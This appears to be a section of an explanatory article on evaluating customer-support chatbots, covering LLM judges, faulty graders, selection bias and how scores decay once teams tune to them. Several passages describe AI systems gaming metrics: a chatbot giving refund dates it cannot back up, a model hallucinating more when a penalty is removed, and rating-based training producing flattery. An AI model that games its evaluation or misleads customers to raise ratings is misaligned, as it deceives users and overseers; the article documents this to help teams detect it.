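The live result is better evidence than the offline scores of what customers like, but not of whether the chatbot followed the rules. Gong and Bamba give a simulated DoorDash conversation in which a customer's order is missing three cookies and some pulled pork. She gets a $55 refund and thanks the chatbot warmly. The judge passed the chatbot on empathy and accuracy but failed it on policy, and also for being wordy, repetitive and robotic. A real customer might well have rated that chat 5 out of 5, but if the refund did break the policy, that rating is no reason to launch the chatbot.

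Judges can also miss improvements. *SkillChain* (2026) compares two versions of a shopping assistant that answers questions about images. For practical help, one of the categories tested, the judge scored the two versions almost the same, but human raters strongly preferred the new one in side-by-side comparisons. The paper suggests that the judge underrates improvements on open-ended requests. If the judge's score for such requests doesn't improve, that is a reason to have people compare replies before dropping the new version, especially since reading 100 pairs takes about a day.

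When the live result contradicts everything else, the offline test itself may be faulty. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a test of scientific computing. The grader had rejected "96.12" when the correct answer was "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce, faults that the score alone would not have revealed. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive set-up, the model scored 95 percent.

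### Why a score fails once people tune to it

An offline score can predict satisfaction because what it measures usually accompanied good service in past versions, but tuning can raise the score without improving the service. Suppose a judge checks whether the reply gave the customer a refund date. Older versions that gave dates had looked up the order, so the judge's pass rate predicted CSAT well. The team then adds "always give a date" to the prompt, and the chatbot gives one even when the lookup fails. The pass rate rises from 70 to 95 percent, but customers start to phone when their money doesn't arrive by the date they were given.

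Gao and colleagues ran a controlled version of this. They trained OlaMind once with all its rewards and once without the penalty for hallucination.

| | All rewards | No hallucination penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue quality (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.07 |
| Policy compliance (1 to 5) | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| Tool calls (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Hallucination rate | 19.7% | 32.7% |

A team that looked only at the three service scores would have rated the second model as equal or slightly better, although it hallucinated in 13 percent more of the test cases. OlaBench revealed the problem because it also measures hallucination. A company's own tests may not cover the fault that tuning produces.

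Customer ratings can fail in the same way when a system is trained to raise them. For its April 2025 ChatGPT update, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. A support chatbot tuned to raise CSAT could learn to promise early refund dates, because most customers answer the survey before the date arrives.

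When a team picks the prompt with the highest test score, that score tends to be too high, even if the team tested honestly. Suppose a team writes 20 equally good prompts, each with a true pass rate of 80 percent, and tests each on a separate set of 400 conversations. Chance typically shifts each measured rate by about 2 points. The highest of the 20 rates will average about 83.7 percent, and the team will report an improvement of nearly four points that doesn't exist. Testing the chosen prompt on new conversations removes this bias.

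A score can stay useful even when a team tunes a system against it. Nubank based the changes in each new version on failures in its offline tests, and tNPS rose along with the offline scores. The judges asked whether the agent had done specific parts of the job, such as checking the delivery data, and it is hard to get better at those without serving customers better. An agent can more easily game a general question such as "was the reply helpful?"

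Several habits slow the decay:

- Keep a sealed set of scenarios that nobody reads or tunes on, and run it only on versions that are about to go live.
- Test both sides of every rule, as with refund requests that the chatbot should refuse. Anthropic found that testing only whether an agent searches the web when it should can produce one that searches for almost everything.
- Track something that nobody is trying to improve, such as slot errors or repeat contacts within a week. If the tuned score climbs while these get worse, stop tuning.
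- Replace tests that every version passes. They can still catch regressions, but they can't rank versions.
- Repeat the comparison with past releases, using only those since tuning began. If the judge's rho was 0.94 before and is 0.3 over the next eight releases, go back to reading transcripts and rewrite the judge before using it to choose another version.
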